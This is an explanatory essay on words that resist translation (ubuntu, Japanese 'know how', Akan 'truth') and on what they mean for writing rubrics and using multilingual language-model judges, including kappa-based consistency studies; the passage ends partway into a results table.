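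## Ubuntu, a word English has borrowed

*Ubuntu* is easier for a grader to overlook than *Dasein*, which is recognizably German and may prompt them to look for an explanation. South African judges use *ubuntu* in judgments written in English, and books on management and reconciliation recommend it to readers who speak no African language. An English-speaking grader may therefore assume they already know what it means, and could still misunderstand it when an answer keeps the original word.

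### The word and the proverb

*Ubuntu* comes from the Nguni languages of southern Africa, such as isiZulu and isiXhosa. The prefix *ubu-* forms abstract nouns, and the root *-ntu* also appears in *umuntu*, "person", and its plural *abantu*. Together they suggest "personhood" or "humanness". Many other African languages have related words, such as *umundu* in Kikuyu, and writers often treat them as equivalent. Gade (2013), in *Ubuntu and Restorative Justice*, warns that nobody has properly checked what speakers of those languages mean by them.

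In everyday use, ubuntu is something a person can have or lack. Archbishop Desmond Tutu explained that *u nobuntu*, "he or she has ubuntu", is high praise for someone generous, hospitable and compassionate. An official in Gauteng province told Gade that a person of any colour can be *ongenabuntu*, a human being without humanity.

Most English accounts of ubuntu begin with a proverb, *umuntu ngumuntu ngabantu*, usually translated as "a person is a person through other persons". The philosopher Thaddeus Metz gives it two senses in a collection edited by Ukpokolo (2017), *Themes, Issues and Problems in African Philosophy*. It can be read as a statement of fact, that who we are depends on a community, or as an instruction to become a person in a fuller sense by supporting others. English speakers seldom use "person" as praise, so they can easily miss the second sense.

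### How the written accounts changed

Gade searched Google Books for old uses of the word ubuntu and found 31 texts from before 1950, the earliest from 1846. As far as he could tell, people of European descent wrote all of them. They translated it as "human nature", "humanity", "good moral disposition" and, in one case, "true good fellowship and sympathy in joy and in sorrow". He thinks all these phrases can describe a quality of a human being, though he admits that "humanity" could also mean the human race.

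Broader definitions appeared from the 1960s, when a few authors connected ubuntu with a philosophy or an ethic. In the 1970s some called it African humanism. In 1980, as white minority rule ended in Zimbabwe, Stanlake and Tommie Marie Samkange published *Hunhuism or Ubuntuism*, the first book on the subject that Gade knows of. They presented ubuntu as the basis of a political philosophy and drew policies from it, including a government of national unity and limits on private ownership of land.

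South Africa's interim constitution of 1993 declared "a need for ubuntu but not for victimization", without defining the word. Writers soon supplied definitions, and many of them used the proverb that people are people through other people. Gade found only one earlier text, from 1992, that connects the word with the proverb. By 2005 some authors were claiming that the proverb is what *ubuntu* means when "literally translated". This is wrong, because *ubuntu* is a single noun and the proverb is a whole sentence.

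Gade thinks Augustine Shutte's *Philosophy for Africa* (1993) did much to establish the connection. Shutte, a South African philosopher of British descent, discussed the proverb at length in the book, but Gade found the word "ubuntu" in only one sentence. Two years later, Shutte added a foreword to the American edition that said the book was about ubuntu. He later told Gade that he couldn't remember where he had first heard the word.

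This history is better evidence of what authors wrote than of what people said. The 1992 text already describes ubuntu as "based on" the proverb, as if readers would recognise the connection, so people may have linked the two in speech long before. Gade's yearly counts of the word are also hard to interpret. They rise from 57 in 1992 to 832 in 1997 and 12,600 in 2009, but the later figures probably include manuals for Ubuntu, an operating system released in 2004.

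Defenders of the newer definitions could reply that the philosophy was always implicit in the quality. Gade answers that the two are still different things. The difference affects translation, because "humaneness" suits the quality and "humanism" suits the philosophy, but neither suits both. By the working definition, ubuntu is untranslatable in any argument that moves from one sense to the other.

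### What South Africans told Gade

Between 2008 and 2010 Gade interviewed South Africans of African descent, among them victims of apartheid, Zulu leaders, politicians and former members of the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated apartheid-era crimes. He combined the interviews with published statements and sorted the answers into two groups. Some defined ubuntu as a moral quality of a person, and others as a philosophy, an ethic or a worldview according to which persons are interconnected. Some speakers gave both kinds of answer.

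Many of them associated ubuntu with forgiveness. Cecilia Hlokofa, who was injured in the attack that killed her husband, spoke in isiXhosa. Her interpreter translated her as saying that she should stay calm with someone who had wronged her and even be "apologetic". The interpreter then explained this as "You have to forgive!", and Hlokofa agreed. But it is more surprising for an injured person to apologize than to forgive, and an English summary would probably leave out that detail.

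The speakers also disagreed about who counts as a person. Mfuniselwa John Bhengu, a former member of parliament, included all human beings. The journalist Fred Khumalo recalled that in the township where he grew up, *abantu* meant black people, not whites. The politician Mangosuthu Buthelezi blamed such usage on the apartheid government, which had made "Bantu" an official label for black people. Others thought that people could lose the status by behaving badly. Bhekithemba Mchunu, an adviser to traditional leaders in KwaZulu-Natal, said that people sometimes kill a murderer or rapist "for the sake of protecting ubuntu", because they no longer regard him as a person.

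The South African Constitutional Court, by contrast, has held that ubuntu is incompatible with the death penalty. A grader who knew ubuntu only from the court's judgments would think an answer that reported Mchunu's use of the word was simply mistaken. The grader might have good moral reasons to reject what Mchunu describes, but Mchunu's account is still evidence of how some speakers use the word.

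Gade does not say how common each view is. His research was about reconciliation after apartheid, and many of his interviewees had taken part in the commission's work, which may have made forgiveness more prominent than in ordinary conversation.

### Metz's principle of right action

In an article of 2007, Metz set out to turn ubuntu into a moral theory that philosophers could compare with utilitarianism or Kant's ethics. He wanted a single principle that explains what all right actions have in common, and he looked for it as follows:

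1. He lists six moral judgments that he takes Africans and Westerners to share, such as that killing innocent people for money is wrong.
2. He adds six that he considers more common in Africa. For example, it is wrong to decide policy by majority vote instead of seeking consensus, or to make retribution a central aim of criminal justice.
3. He takes six candidate principles from the literature on African ethics, or from what it suggests, and asks which one best implies and explains all twelve judgments.

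One candidate principle is to promote the well-being of others. Metz objects that it could permit stealing or racial discrimination if the total benefit were large enough. Another, which he considers probably the most common reading of ubuntu, is to realize one's own nature by relating well to others. He replies that this gives the wrong reason for helping someone, because I should help you for your good and not mainly to become a better person myself.

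Metz prefers the principle that an action is "right just insofar as it produces harmony and reduces discord". Harmony here combines a shared sense of identity with acting for one another's sake, which Metz compares to friendship or a broad sense of love. On this view, murder and deception are wrong because they are deeply unfriendly.

The philosopher Allen Wood pointed out that the principle would require treating people badly whenever this slightly increased harmony in the long run. In *Ubuntu as a Moral Theory*, a reply to four critics, Metz says he is "absolutely convinced" by this criticism of the bare principle. He suggests adding limits, for example that nobody may promote harmony by degrading another person's dignity. Oyowe, another critic, notes that without such limits, promoting friendly relationships could justify sacrificing individual freedom. A reference answer that quotes only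 the original principle would leave out a correction that Metz accepts.

### Ramose's objection and Metz's reply

The South African philosopher Mogobe Ramose thinks this approach misrepresents African ethics. In *But Hans Kelsen was not born in Africa* (2007), he compares Metz's principle with the Austrian legal theorist Hans Kelsen's *Grundnorm*, a basic norm that is supposed to underlie a whole legal system. Ramose argues African ethics needs no such foundation. He also rejects Metz's distinction between describing a people's morality and constructing a moral theory. In his view, Kwasi Wiredu and the Congolese theologian Bénézet Bujo analyse African ethics systematically without looking for a basic norm.

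Ramose starts from the structure of the word, which he writes *ubu-ntu*. He takes *ubu-* to stand for being in general and *-ntu* for the point at which being takes a particular form, and he insists that the two can't be separated. *Ubuntu and the concept of cosmopolitanism* explains his phrase "being becoming" as the idea that human beings are always in the process of becoming. On this account, ubuntu is a description of what exists before it is a guide to how to act. Ramose later distinguished this philosophical *ubu-ntu* from the ubuntu of everyday speech in *Better see than look at Ramose* (2022).

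Other writers share some of his unease. In *African Philosophy in the Eyes of the West*, Etieyibo (2016) calls Metz's presentation "brilliant" but uses it as an example of a culturally imperialistic way of doing African philosophy. In *Ubuntu and the globalisation of Southern African thought and society*, Wim van Binsbergen describes ubuntu philosophy as an outsider's reconstruction of ideas that remain implicit in village and family life, put into "an alien globalised format". His criticism seems to apply to Ramose's metaphysics as much as to Metz's principle, since villagers don't usually discuss being in general.

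Metz replies that using a Western method doesn't make the result Western. If Western scientists proved that a plant native to South Africa can heal, it would still make sense to call it a South African treatment. He argues that the judgments supporting his principle are likewise more common in Africa, whatever method he used to organise them. He also denies that looking for one principle commits him to an unchanging African essence, because he claims only to describe tendencies. Even if no single principle can account for African moral judgments, he thinks philosophers would have to search thoroughly for one before they could be confident of that.

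The comparison with the plant answers the charge that Metz's theory can't be African, but it is a weaker reply to Ramose, who also objects to what the method leaves out. A chemist who tests a plant keeps the active ingredient and discards the rest, which is fine if the rest does nothing. Metz openly sets aside ubuntu as a worldview and whole way of life. He stipulates that his principle must not depend on God or the ancestors, and he draws his candidates from what he calls the "(English-speaking) literature". These are reasonable limits for a theory of right action, but they exclude most of what Ramose considers essential.

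Ramose's position has weaknesses too. The structure of a word is poor evidence for a theory of reality, since speakers can use an abstract noun correctly without holding any view about being. Metz notes that Ramose elsewhere credits Wiredu with a central principle for the ethics of the Akan people of Ghana, that life is mutual aid. If so, looking for a central principle is not foreign to African philosophy.

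### Three answers about a savings club

Suppose someone asks, in English, what ubuntu requires of a savings club when a member who stole from it has repaid the money and wants to rejoin. An answer based on Metz reads:

They should let her back. An action is right to the extent that it produces harmony, which means sharing an identity and acting for one another's sake. The theft damaged both. Turning her away would make the division permanent, while readmitting her would give everyone a chance to repair it.

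An answer based on Ramose reads:

The club should let the woman who stole back in, though not because a rule requires it. *Ubu-ntu* means that being is always becoming, so nobody in the club is a finished person. By stealing, she failed to treat the others as human and diminished her own humanity. She recovers it by making amends, and the others become more human by recognising her humanity.

A third answer uses the everyday sense:

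Someone who robs her friends has no ubuntu, but it takes some to come back and face them. If her friends have ubuntu, they will let her in.

The rubric writer has taken the reference answer from English-language articles. It says that ubuntu is the principle that a person is a person through other persons, that it values harmony above punishment, and that the club should therefore readmit her. Four criteria follow:

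- states the moral principle that ubuntu provides (+3)
- derives the recommendation from that principle (+3)
- considers how the theft affected relations among the members (+2)
- says clearly whether to readmit her (+2)

The Metz answer earns all 10 points. The Ramose answer earns 4 because it deliberately offers no principle, and a strict judge would give the everyday answer only 2, for its recommendation. The judge might even take "has no ubuntu" for a misunderstanding, since the reference answer defines ubuntu as a principle, not something a person can have or lack. Yet the everyday answer is the closest of the three to Tutu's *u nobuntu* and to the sense in Gade's oldest sources.

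The Ramose answer doesn't tell the club what to do if the thief hasn't repaid the money. A rubric writer could defend the two criteria about principles on the grounds that a principle might. But an answer could give that guidance without stating a principle of right action, so the criteria should ask for the guidance instead.

If the first two criteria instead gave points for explaining the sense in which an answer uses "ubuntu" and for showing how that meaning bears on the decision, the Metz and Ramose answers would both earn 10. The everyday answer would probably gain 3 points for applying the word and none for explaining it, which seems fair.

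A gloss helps with *li* and *Dasein* but can cause more confusion with ubuntu. The obvious gloss is the proverb "a person is a person through other persons". Gade found that authors cite it whether they take ubuntu to be a quality, an ethic or a worldview. All three answers could therefore include it in brackets, and a judge might then read them all as versions of Metz's account. A useful gloss would have to specify which account of ubuntu the answer relies on.

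Metz and Ramose conducted their dispute in English, so the disagreement isn't simply between English and African languages. Ramose also discusses ubuntu, as a philosophical concept and as an ethic that people live by, in *Ubuntu Beyond the Canon*, an English interview with Graness (2026). But a grader who relies on English sources gets an uneven sample. Gade counted 23 articles mentioning ubuntu in the *South African Journal of Philosophy*, and only four were by authors of African descent. In *Philosophical racism and ubuntu*, Cees Maris argues that ubuntu should not be a decisive constitutional standard because it is an "essentially contested" concept, one whose meaning is itself under dispute. A rubric writer can be less strict and accept any established account that the answer explains and applies consistently.

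A direct way to test whether the judge can do this is to ask philosophers who speak isiZulu or isiXhosa to grade the three answers by the revised criteria, then compare their marks with the judge's. If the philosophers accepted "has no ubuntu" as ordinary usage and the judge marked it as an error, the judge would have misread the word even though nobody had translated it. Testing the judge's isiZulu wouldn't reveal that mistake, because a model could read every sentence containing *ubuntu* correctly in isiZulu and still apply Metz's definition when it grades in English.

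## Knowing how, where English and Japanese speakers disagree

*Li*, *dharma*, *Dasein* and *ubuntu* are well known to be difficult, so a careful grader has some warning. There is no such warning for "know how", an everyday English expression with standard Japanese translations. But when researchers described the same person to English and Japanese speakers and asked whether he knows how to do something, most English speakers gave one answer and most Japanese speakers gave the other.

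### Skiing from a book and singing after surgery

Tom, a first-year student, is about to go skiing with friends and has never skied. He doesn't want them to find out, so he spends a few days reading a beginners' book from cover to cover and watching skiing videos again and again. Does Tom know how to ski? The philosopher Masaharu Mizumoto asked 99 English speakers and 108 Japanese speakers this question online, each in their own language, and reports the results in *Knowledge-How, Ability, and Linguistic Variance*. Only 19% of the English speakers said yes, compared with 68% of the Japanese speakers.

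A separate survey described a schoolboy called Ken who sings so badly that people giggle. His father hires a doctor to operate on him while he sleeps and make him a good singer, and nobody tells Ken. The next time he goes to karaoke, he sings perfectly, to his surprise. Asked whether Ken now knows how to sing well, 79% of 98 English speakers said yes, but only 17% of 103 Japanese speakers did.

| Case | Has he studied a method? | Can he do it? | English speakers saying yes | Japanese speakers saying yes |
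|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom, skiing | Yes | Probably not yet | 19% | 68% |
| Ken, singing | No | Yes | 79% | 17% |

Most of the English speakers surveyed judge know-how by ability, while most of the Japanese speakers seem to judge it by whether the person has learned what to do. Mizumoto concludes that ability is neither necessary nor sufficient for what the Japanese phrase expresses. In each survey, about a fifth to a third of speakers disagreed with the majority of their own language group.

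An earlier study by Mizumoto, Shun Tsugita and Yu Izumi found the same pattern with smaller gaps. 18% of English speakers and 58% of Japanese speakers said that Tom knows how to ski, while 70% of English speakers and 22% of Japanese speakers said that Ken knows how to sing. Each participant read several stories, and the one about Tom ended by calling him athletic and good at sports. Some Japanese readers might have taken that to mean he could already ski. In the later study, Mizumoto removed that ending and gave each participant only one story, and both gaps grew.

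### Why a bad translation is unlikely

The simplest explanation for the disagreement would be a mistranslated question, so two professional translators compared the English and Japanese stories. The Japanese phrase is about as close to the English as the two grammars allow. In *Knowing How in Japanese*, Izumi, Tsugita and Mizumoto give the sentence *Hana-wa doo oyogu ka shitte-iru*, in which *doo* means "how", *oyogu* means "swim", *shitte-iru* means "knows", and *ka* marks an embedded question. Japanese speakers can also say that someone knows the "swim-way". Mizumoto used the "way" wording for Tom and the "how" wording for Ken, while the earlier study used "how" for both. The disagreement therefore doesn't depend on one choice of phrase.

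Another survey by the same three researchers included cases where the two groups ought to agree. Participants marked the sentences that sounded unnatural to them. In one, someone who has read a book on swimming says, "I know how to swim, though I can't swim." About 63% of English speakers objected to it. Among Japanese speakers, 16% objected to the version with "how" and 3% to the version with "way". The gap was similar for a sentence about wiggling one's ears. But around 80% of every group objected to "I know how to spell 'silhouette,' though I can't spell it correctly," since someone who knows which letters to write in which order can normally spell the word. About 40% of each group objected to a sentence about solving a puzzle. The groups differed only over physical skills, so the Japanese participants weren't simply readier to accept odd sentences.

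A translator could make the Japanese answers look more like the English ones by asking whether Tom *can* ski. Japanese speakers normally talk about physical skills this way, and the researchers found almost no natural examples online of the "know how" constructions used for such skills. But "can" isn't equivalent to "know how" in English, since a pianist who has lost her arms may still know how to play the piano although she can't play it. Both translations therefore change what follows from the original, the usual Japanese phrase in Tom's case and "can" in the pianist's, so "know how" fits the working definition of an untranslatable term if a set phrase counts as a single word.

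Mizumoto infers that the two phrases express different concepts, which this reference calls a concept mismatch. The alternative he takes most seriously is that Japanese speakers may be culturally more inclined to believe that someone who studies a book and some videos will be able to ski. In that case, the groups disagree about Tom rather than about "know how". Mizumoto answers that he knows of no research reporting such a belief. This is weak support for his view, because few researchers would have had a reason to look for it, but the belief also wouldn't explain the answers about Ken.

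Two additions to the survey would test the cultural explanation more directly. One is to ask participants whether Tom can ski. If both groups say no, they agree on the facts and differ only over the word. The other is to recruit bilingual people and randomly assign each person a question in English or Japanese. If their answers still depend on the language, upbringing can't be the explanation.

### What a sentence suggests and what it means

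Some philosophers think that even in English, "know how" only suggests ability and doesn't strictly mean it. Linguists call this kind of suggestion *conversational implicature*. Someone who says "Some of the guests have left" suggests that others are still there, but hasn't said anything false if they have all gone. Similarly, "Tom knows how to ski" might be true but misleading enough that English speakers reject it. On this view, English and Japanese share a concept and differ only in what people conventionally take the phrase to suggest.

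This explanation would account for Tom but not for Ken. If "know how" means having learned a method and merely suggests ability, Ken does not know how to sing well, and most English speakers were wrong to say that he does. The explanation would need a second implicature, in the opposite direction, for Ken's case. Mizumoto considers this extremely unlikely, though he doesn't claim to have ruled it out.

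The sentence about swimming also counts against implicature. Speakers can usually cancel a suggestion without sounding odd, as in "Some of the guests have left, in fact all of them." If "know how" only suggested ability, "I know how to swim, though I can't swim" should sound natural too, but most English speakers found it unnatural. The 37% who accepted it may understand "know how" the way most Japanese speakers understand their phrase, or may have imagined a swimmer with a broken arm.

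Even if the explanation were right, a rubric writer would still have to decide whether a model should answer as speakers of the language do or give a strictly true answer that most of them would reject.

### What one can do and what one should do

Izumi and colleagues offer an account of what the difference in meaning is. They start from the American philosopher Jason Stanley's analysis of the English phrase, and argue that the Japanese constructions have the same general form but a different verb at the crucial point:

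- In English, "Hana knows how to swim" means that there is some way of swimming such that Hana knows that she *can* swim in that way.
- In Japanese, the corresponding sentence means that there is some way of swimming such that Hana knows that one *should* swim in that way.

Linguists call the second kind of meaning *deontic* if the "should" expresses a norm and *teleological* if it concerns the means to a goal. Izumi and colleagues leave open which it is in Japanese. Either way, the account fits both surveys. In the Japanese sense, Tom knows how to ski because he has read how one should ski, and Ken doesn't know how to sing because nobody has taught him how one should sing. The account also covers the spelling example, because someone who knows which letters one should write can normally write them.

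The phrases also differ in grammar. The English sentence "Hana's father knows how to give birth" is odd because it is about the father himself giving birth, while the Japanese counterpart can mean that he knows how Hana will give birth. No other short Japanese phrase is a better translation, so a sceptic who rejected this one because of the difference would in effect be saying that "know how" has no exact Japanese equivalent.

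If the deontic reading is right, English and Japanese speakers are answering different questions about Tom, so they don't contradict each other. Each group could probably accept the other's answer once somebody explained it. One way to test this is to ask English speakers, "Has Tom learned the way one should ski?" Their answers should move towards those of the Japanese speakers, with more of them saying yes for Tom and fewer for Ken. If their answers didn't change, that would be evidence against the deontic account.

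### Whether philosophers mean something technical

Philosophers have argued about knowing how since the 1940s, when Gilbert Ryle denied that it consists in knowing facts. His opponents, the *intellectualists*, hold that knowing how to swim is knowing some fact about a way of swimming. Stanley, the best-known recent defender of this view, bases his main argument on the structure of English sentences.

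Either side could cite the Japanese results in its favor. An intellectualist can say that Tom knows many facts about skiing, that in Japanese this is enough for knowing how, and that the connection with ability is an accident of English. An opponent can reply that the debate was about the skill itself, and that since Japanese speakers don't describe it as knowledge of any kind, it can hardly be knowledge of facts. Mizumoto sets out both arguments without endorsing either.

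Philosophers could dismiss the results more quickly by saying that "knowledge-how" is their technical term for the intelligence people show in skilled action, and that Ryle merely borrowed the nearest English phrase for it. Surveys of ordinary speakers would then be irrelevant, just as what people call "work" is irrelevant to a physicist who has defined work as force times distance.

Mizumoto thinks this defence assumes too much. The physicist has an independent definition, but philosophers have mostly identified the state they are interested in by pointing to cases where English speakers say "know how". A Japanese philosopher who had never learned English would have no obvious reason to group those cases together or count them as knowledge. That philosopher could also say that the Japanese notion is the real one and the English verdicts are mistakes. Stanley himself has written that cognitive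 scientists take the ordinary notions as a guide to their research, which makes it harder to call ordinary usage irrelevant.

The defence would be sound for a philosopher who first defined the technical notion without relying on the English phrase. It also requires a test writer who wants the technical sense to specify it in the question. If the question asks in everyday words whether Tom knows how to ski, a model that answers in the everyday sense hasn't made an error.

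### Two norms that conflict

The surveys raise a problem for anyone who builds or grades a multilingual assistant. *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI* (Mizumoto et al., 2025) describes two norms that such an assistant might be expected to meet. *Cross-linguistic consistency* requires it to give the same verdict on the same case in every language. *Folk consistency* requires its verdict in a language to match the judgments of that language's speakers.

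Each norm is reasonable. A user who asks about a drug dose in English and then in Japanese should get the same answer, and a system that gave different answers in the two languages would seem unreliable. But if a user asks in Japanese whether someone knows how to ski, an assistant that applies the Japanese phrase the way English speakers apply "knows how" is misusing the Japanese phrase.

For most questions a model can satisfy both norms, because the speakers of both languages would give the same answer. It can't do so for Tom. Suppose it has to answer yes or no. Folk consistency requires "no" in English and "yes" in Japanese, while cross-linguistic consistency requires the two answers to be the same. The possible combinations are:

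| English answer | Japanese answer | Cross-linguistic consistency | Folk consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Met | Broken in English |
| No | No | Met | Broken in Japanese |
| No | Yes | Broken | Met |
| Yes | No | Broken | Broken in both |

The same holds for Ken with the folk verdicts reversed. More training data or a more capable model wouldn't help, because none of the four rows meets both norms.

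A longer answer can avoid the conflict by leaving out the disputed phrase. The model can say in both languages that Tom has learned the technique but hasn't skied yet, and respondents in either survey would have little to object to. It can't do this when the test requires a single-word answer.

The conflict also looks less serious if the two phrases do express different concepts. Answering "no" in English and "yes" in Japanese is then no more contradictory than saying that a visitor is tall for a jockey and short for a basketball player. The model has one consistent view of Tom and describes it with two phrases that apply under different conditions. Only its verdict on the translated sentence changes. Cross-linguistic consistency is a good norm for a model's beliefs about the world but a poor one for its choice of words where the concepts don't match. Folk consistency also has limits, because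 most speakers of a language can be wrong about matters of fact. Their majority verdict can settle how to use a word such as *shitte-iru*, but not whether a mushroom is safe to eat.

### Four assistants in 2024

Mizumoto and colleagues also put cases of this kind to ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot between June and September 2024. They asked each question five to ten times in each language. Trials in March had given mostly the same results.

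In the cases about physical ability, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3 gave largely the same verdicts in both languages, while Copilot came closest to the judgments of each language's speakers. When a model gave the same verdict in both languages, it disagreed with the majority of one group. The model may have given matching verdicts because it represented the two phrases almost identically internally, but the verdicts alone can't show this.

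The researchers also tested cases they expected to be uncontroversial, where someone knows how to solve a puzzle, how to get to a restaurant or how to spell "silhouette". The assistants nearly always said yes in both languages, with three exceptions. Claude 3 said yes to the English puzzle question in only four of ten trials, Copilot never said yes in five trials of the Japanese puzzle question, and Gemini never said yes in five trials of the English restaurant question. Mizumoto and colleagues found no consistent effect of language in these cases.

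The exceptions make Copilot's success harder to interpret. On the puzzle, it answered differently in English and Japanese, although the researchers expected speakers of the two languages to agree. So its answers sometimes varied with the language for reasons unrelated to how people use "know how", and its match with speakers on the physical cases could partly be luck. Asking the same question five times measures only how consistently a model answers one wording. Asking about ten different stories once each would show more about whether it had learned the distinction.

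The translations were also less carefully checked than those in the human surveys. The researchers wrote these stories in Japanese and translated them into English with DeepL, without correcting the result. An awkward English sentence might explain an odd "no" from Gemini.

All four products have changed a great deal since, so the 2024 trials don't show how a current model would answer. They would be easy to repeat, and the surveys provide human percentages for comparison. A repeat should include the spelling and puzzle cases, because a model that also answers those differently in Japanese has not learned the Japanese concept.

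### Wiredu on truth in Akan

The question can be translated into Japanese, but the usual answer changes. Kwasi Wiredu argued that translation sometimes leaves no question to answer. His examples come from his first language, Akan, which is spoken in Ghana and also known as Twi.

The *correspondence theory* of truth holds that a statement is true if it corresponds to a fact. This sounds informative in English because "true" and "fact" are different words, so a philosopher can ask how the two are related. Parker English (2022), in a review of Barry Hallen's *Reading Wiredu*, summarizes the argument that Akan does not use different words for a statement's truth and the fact that makes it true. Speakers use the notion of something's *being so* for both. In Akan, the theory then becomes roughly "a statement is so if it is so", which nobody would deny or bother to defend. Wiredu concluded that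 the problem of how truth relates to facts depends on the language used to pose it, and that some philosophical problems are therefore not universal.

He made a similar case about the mind. In Akan, he argued, the mind is the function of thinking and not a thing, and saying that something exists implies that it is somewhere in space. Descartes's question of how a mind outside space can act on a body therefore doesn't arise in Akan as it does in English or French.

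In a talk on contemporary African philosophy, Wiredu listed more than forty concepts, including "truth", "fact", "knowledge" and "belief", that don't translate between English and his own language. In the same talk, he rejected the relativist view that each culture has its own truth, pointing out that human beings share a biology and do manage to communicate across cultures. He thought African philosophers should examine such imported concepts and keep the ones that survive. In *Can Philosophy Be Intercultural?*, he adds that a single language can contain several incompatible systems of ideas, so language must be fairly neutral between them at some level. He also says that a critic who objects to judging an African idea by a Western standard must show what is wrong with that standard.

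One objection is that lacking a pair of words for a distinction doesn't prove that speakers can't make it. Suppose a child says that the lamp is on when it is off. An Akan speaker can surely distinguish the child's remark from the lamp, and can ask what makes a remark about a lamp right or wrong. The correspondence theory tries to answer roughly that question, which Akan speakers can express with a sentence instead of a noun. The theory may sound trivial in Akan only because its shortest translation is a poor one.

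Wiredu partly answers this objection. He argued that a theory of truth has no universal significance unless it explains what it is for something to be so, and this question can be asked in Akan. Both the objection and his reply therefore leave a real question open, but whether it looks like a puzzle about how two kinds of thing, statements and facts, match depends on the language. This conclusion is more modest than the claim that the whole problem disappears, and easier to defend.

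The evidence is also thinner than for "know how". It rests largely on Wiredu's own analysis of his language. Parker English notes that another philosopher, J. T. Bedu-Addo, analysed Akan somewhat differently, and suggests that research in linguistics would strengthen the argument. He also suggests studying what happens when Akan-speaking students learn to discuss these problems in English. If they quickly see the puzzle and can explain it to others in Akan, the language was not much of an obstacle. Surveys on truth are possible. A summary on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, describes studies in which a moral or political element in a statement affected whether Japanese speakers judged it true.

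Even the modest conclusion matters for grading. Suppose a rubric for an essay on truth gives 3 points for explaining how true statements relate to facts. An essay in Akan could explain this carefully, but a literal translation might still read "what is said is so when it is so". An English-speaking judge would probably call that circular and give it no points, even though the original explanation was not circular.

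### Marking the speakers themselves

An answer key written in English would treat the Japanese verdicts on Tom and Ken in much the same way. Suppose a test consists of these two questions, and the key follows the English majority, with "no" for Tom and "yes" for Ken. Based on the survey figures, English speakers would get 81% and 79% right, an average of 80%. Japanese speakers, answering in Japanese, would get 32% and 17% right, an average of about 25%, which is below the 50% expected from tossing a coin. If the key followed the Japanese majority instead, Japanese speakers would average about 76% and English speakers 20%.

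A developer who saw a model score 80% in English and 25% in Japanese would probably conclude that its Japanese was weak, though nobody would conclude from the first result that Japanese adults are bad at reasoning about skills. The developer might then train the model until the gap closed, which would teach it to use a common Japanese phrase in a way that most Japanese speakers reject. A developer who followed Davidson's advice to assume that speakers are right about most things would suspect the answer key first.

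Writing a separate key for each language would avoid this mistake, but it would still mark about a third of the Japanese speakers wrong about Tom. To test whether a model understands Tom's situation, graders can check whether it recognises that he has studied the technique but has never skied. The key has to come from Japanese speakers' judgments if graders want to test whether the model uses the Japanese phrase as those speakers do.

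## Model judges whose verdicts change with the language

A model judge may apply the same answer key differently in English and in Japanese, so a good key doesn't guarantee fair grades. Researchers look for this problem with *parallel* data, meaning the same questions and answers in several languages. If a judge accepts an answer in German but rejects its Thai translation, one verdict is wrong, unless the translation changed which verdict is correct.

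### An early test with five judges

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested five models that developers often used as judges: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, the open models Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, and Aya Expanse, which its developers had trained specifically for many languages. The tests covered 25 languages and five tasks: questions about a passage, school mathematics, translation, summaries and dialogue. Each model marked answers as correct or incorrect and, in a separate run, graded them from 1 to 5. All instructions were in English.

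The test used only the official correct answers, because wrong answers that match exactly across languages are hard to find. An ideal judge would have accepted every answer. GPT-4o accepted 92% of the answers about passages but only 66% of the summaries, and Aya accepted 56% of the mathematics answers.

To measure consistency, Fu and Liu treated each language as a separate rater and calculated *Fleiss' kappa*, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two raters. They report an average of about 0.3, but the individual figures they print average 0.24 for the yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for the grades. Verdicts in Spanish and German matched the English ones better than verdicts in Telugu did.

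Larger models were not clearly more consistent. Versions of Qwen with 7 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) showed no steady trend, and the 14-billion version did better than the largest on translations. Aya did no better overall than Qwen despite its multilingual training. This is only weak evidence about such training, since Aya differs from the other judges in many ways. A stronger test would compare one model before and after multilingual training. Asking for an explanation with each grade did help, raising GPT-4o's kappa from 0.25 to 0.32 on the passage questions.

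### What a kappa of 0.3 means

Two raters who say "correct" nearly every time will usually agree, even if neither has read the answers. Kappa therefore counts only the agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement, the share of all pairs of languages in which the judge gave the same verdict on the same question. Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, calculated by squaring each verdict's share of the total and adding the squares. Kappa is 1 if the verdicts always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance.

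If a judge calls 97% of answers correct in every language, chance agreement is 0.97² + 0.03² = 0.942. An observed agreement of 96% then gives a kappa of (0.96 − 0.942) / (1 − 0.942), or about 0.31. So a judge can give the same verdict in 96 of every 100 comparisons and still get roughly the kappa that Fu and Liu reported. If the judge called half of the answers correct, the same 96% agreement would give a kappa of 0.92.

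The formula also works backwards. The table uses three of their printed results to calculate how often the verdicts agreed.

| Judge and task | Answers accepted | Kappa | Observed agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, passage questions | 97.7% | 0.14 | 96% |
| Aya, mathematics | 56.3% | 0.19 | 60% |
| GPT-4o, summaries | 65.6% | 0.54 | 79% |

GPT-3.5 has the lowest kappa of the three, although its verdicts depended least on the language. Aya's 60% agreement is a real failure, since chance alone would give 51%.

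Using only correct answers causes the problem. Every rejection is then a mistake, so kappa measures whether a judge's mistakes fall on the same questions in every language. A judge that makes a few scattered mistakes gets a kappa near zero. The formula gives no result for a perfect judge because it divides zero by zero. A judge that accepted every answer without reading it would be 100% accurate.

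Statisticians disagree about whether the problem is kappa or the data. As *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) recounts, Gwet objects that the formula for chance agreement assumes that raters make every rating at random. Kraemer and colleagues reply that high reliability is hard to show with any measure when the rated items are nearly all alike. Kraemer's reply fits this case well, because a test with no wrong answers can't show whether a judge would recognize one.

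Some recent studies of model judges avoid kappa or warn about it. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports raw agreement and two alternative measures for its skewed data instead of Cohen's kappa. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026) collected over a million scores from four open models, mostly for human-written reference answers. Kappa fell towards zero despite substantial raw agreement, which they attribute to skewed scores rather than genuine disagreement.

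### Adding wrong answers

A newer test by the same two researchers and a colleague includes wrong answers. In *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?*, Liu, Fan and Fu (2026) showed each judge the right answer and, separately, a wrong answer to each of 311 multiple-choice questions in 23 languages. A good judge should accept half of these answers, so chance agreement is about 0.5 and kappa is easier to interpret.

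| Judge | Accuracy | Same verdict as in English | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
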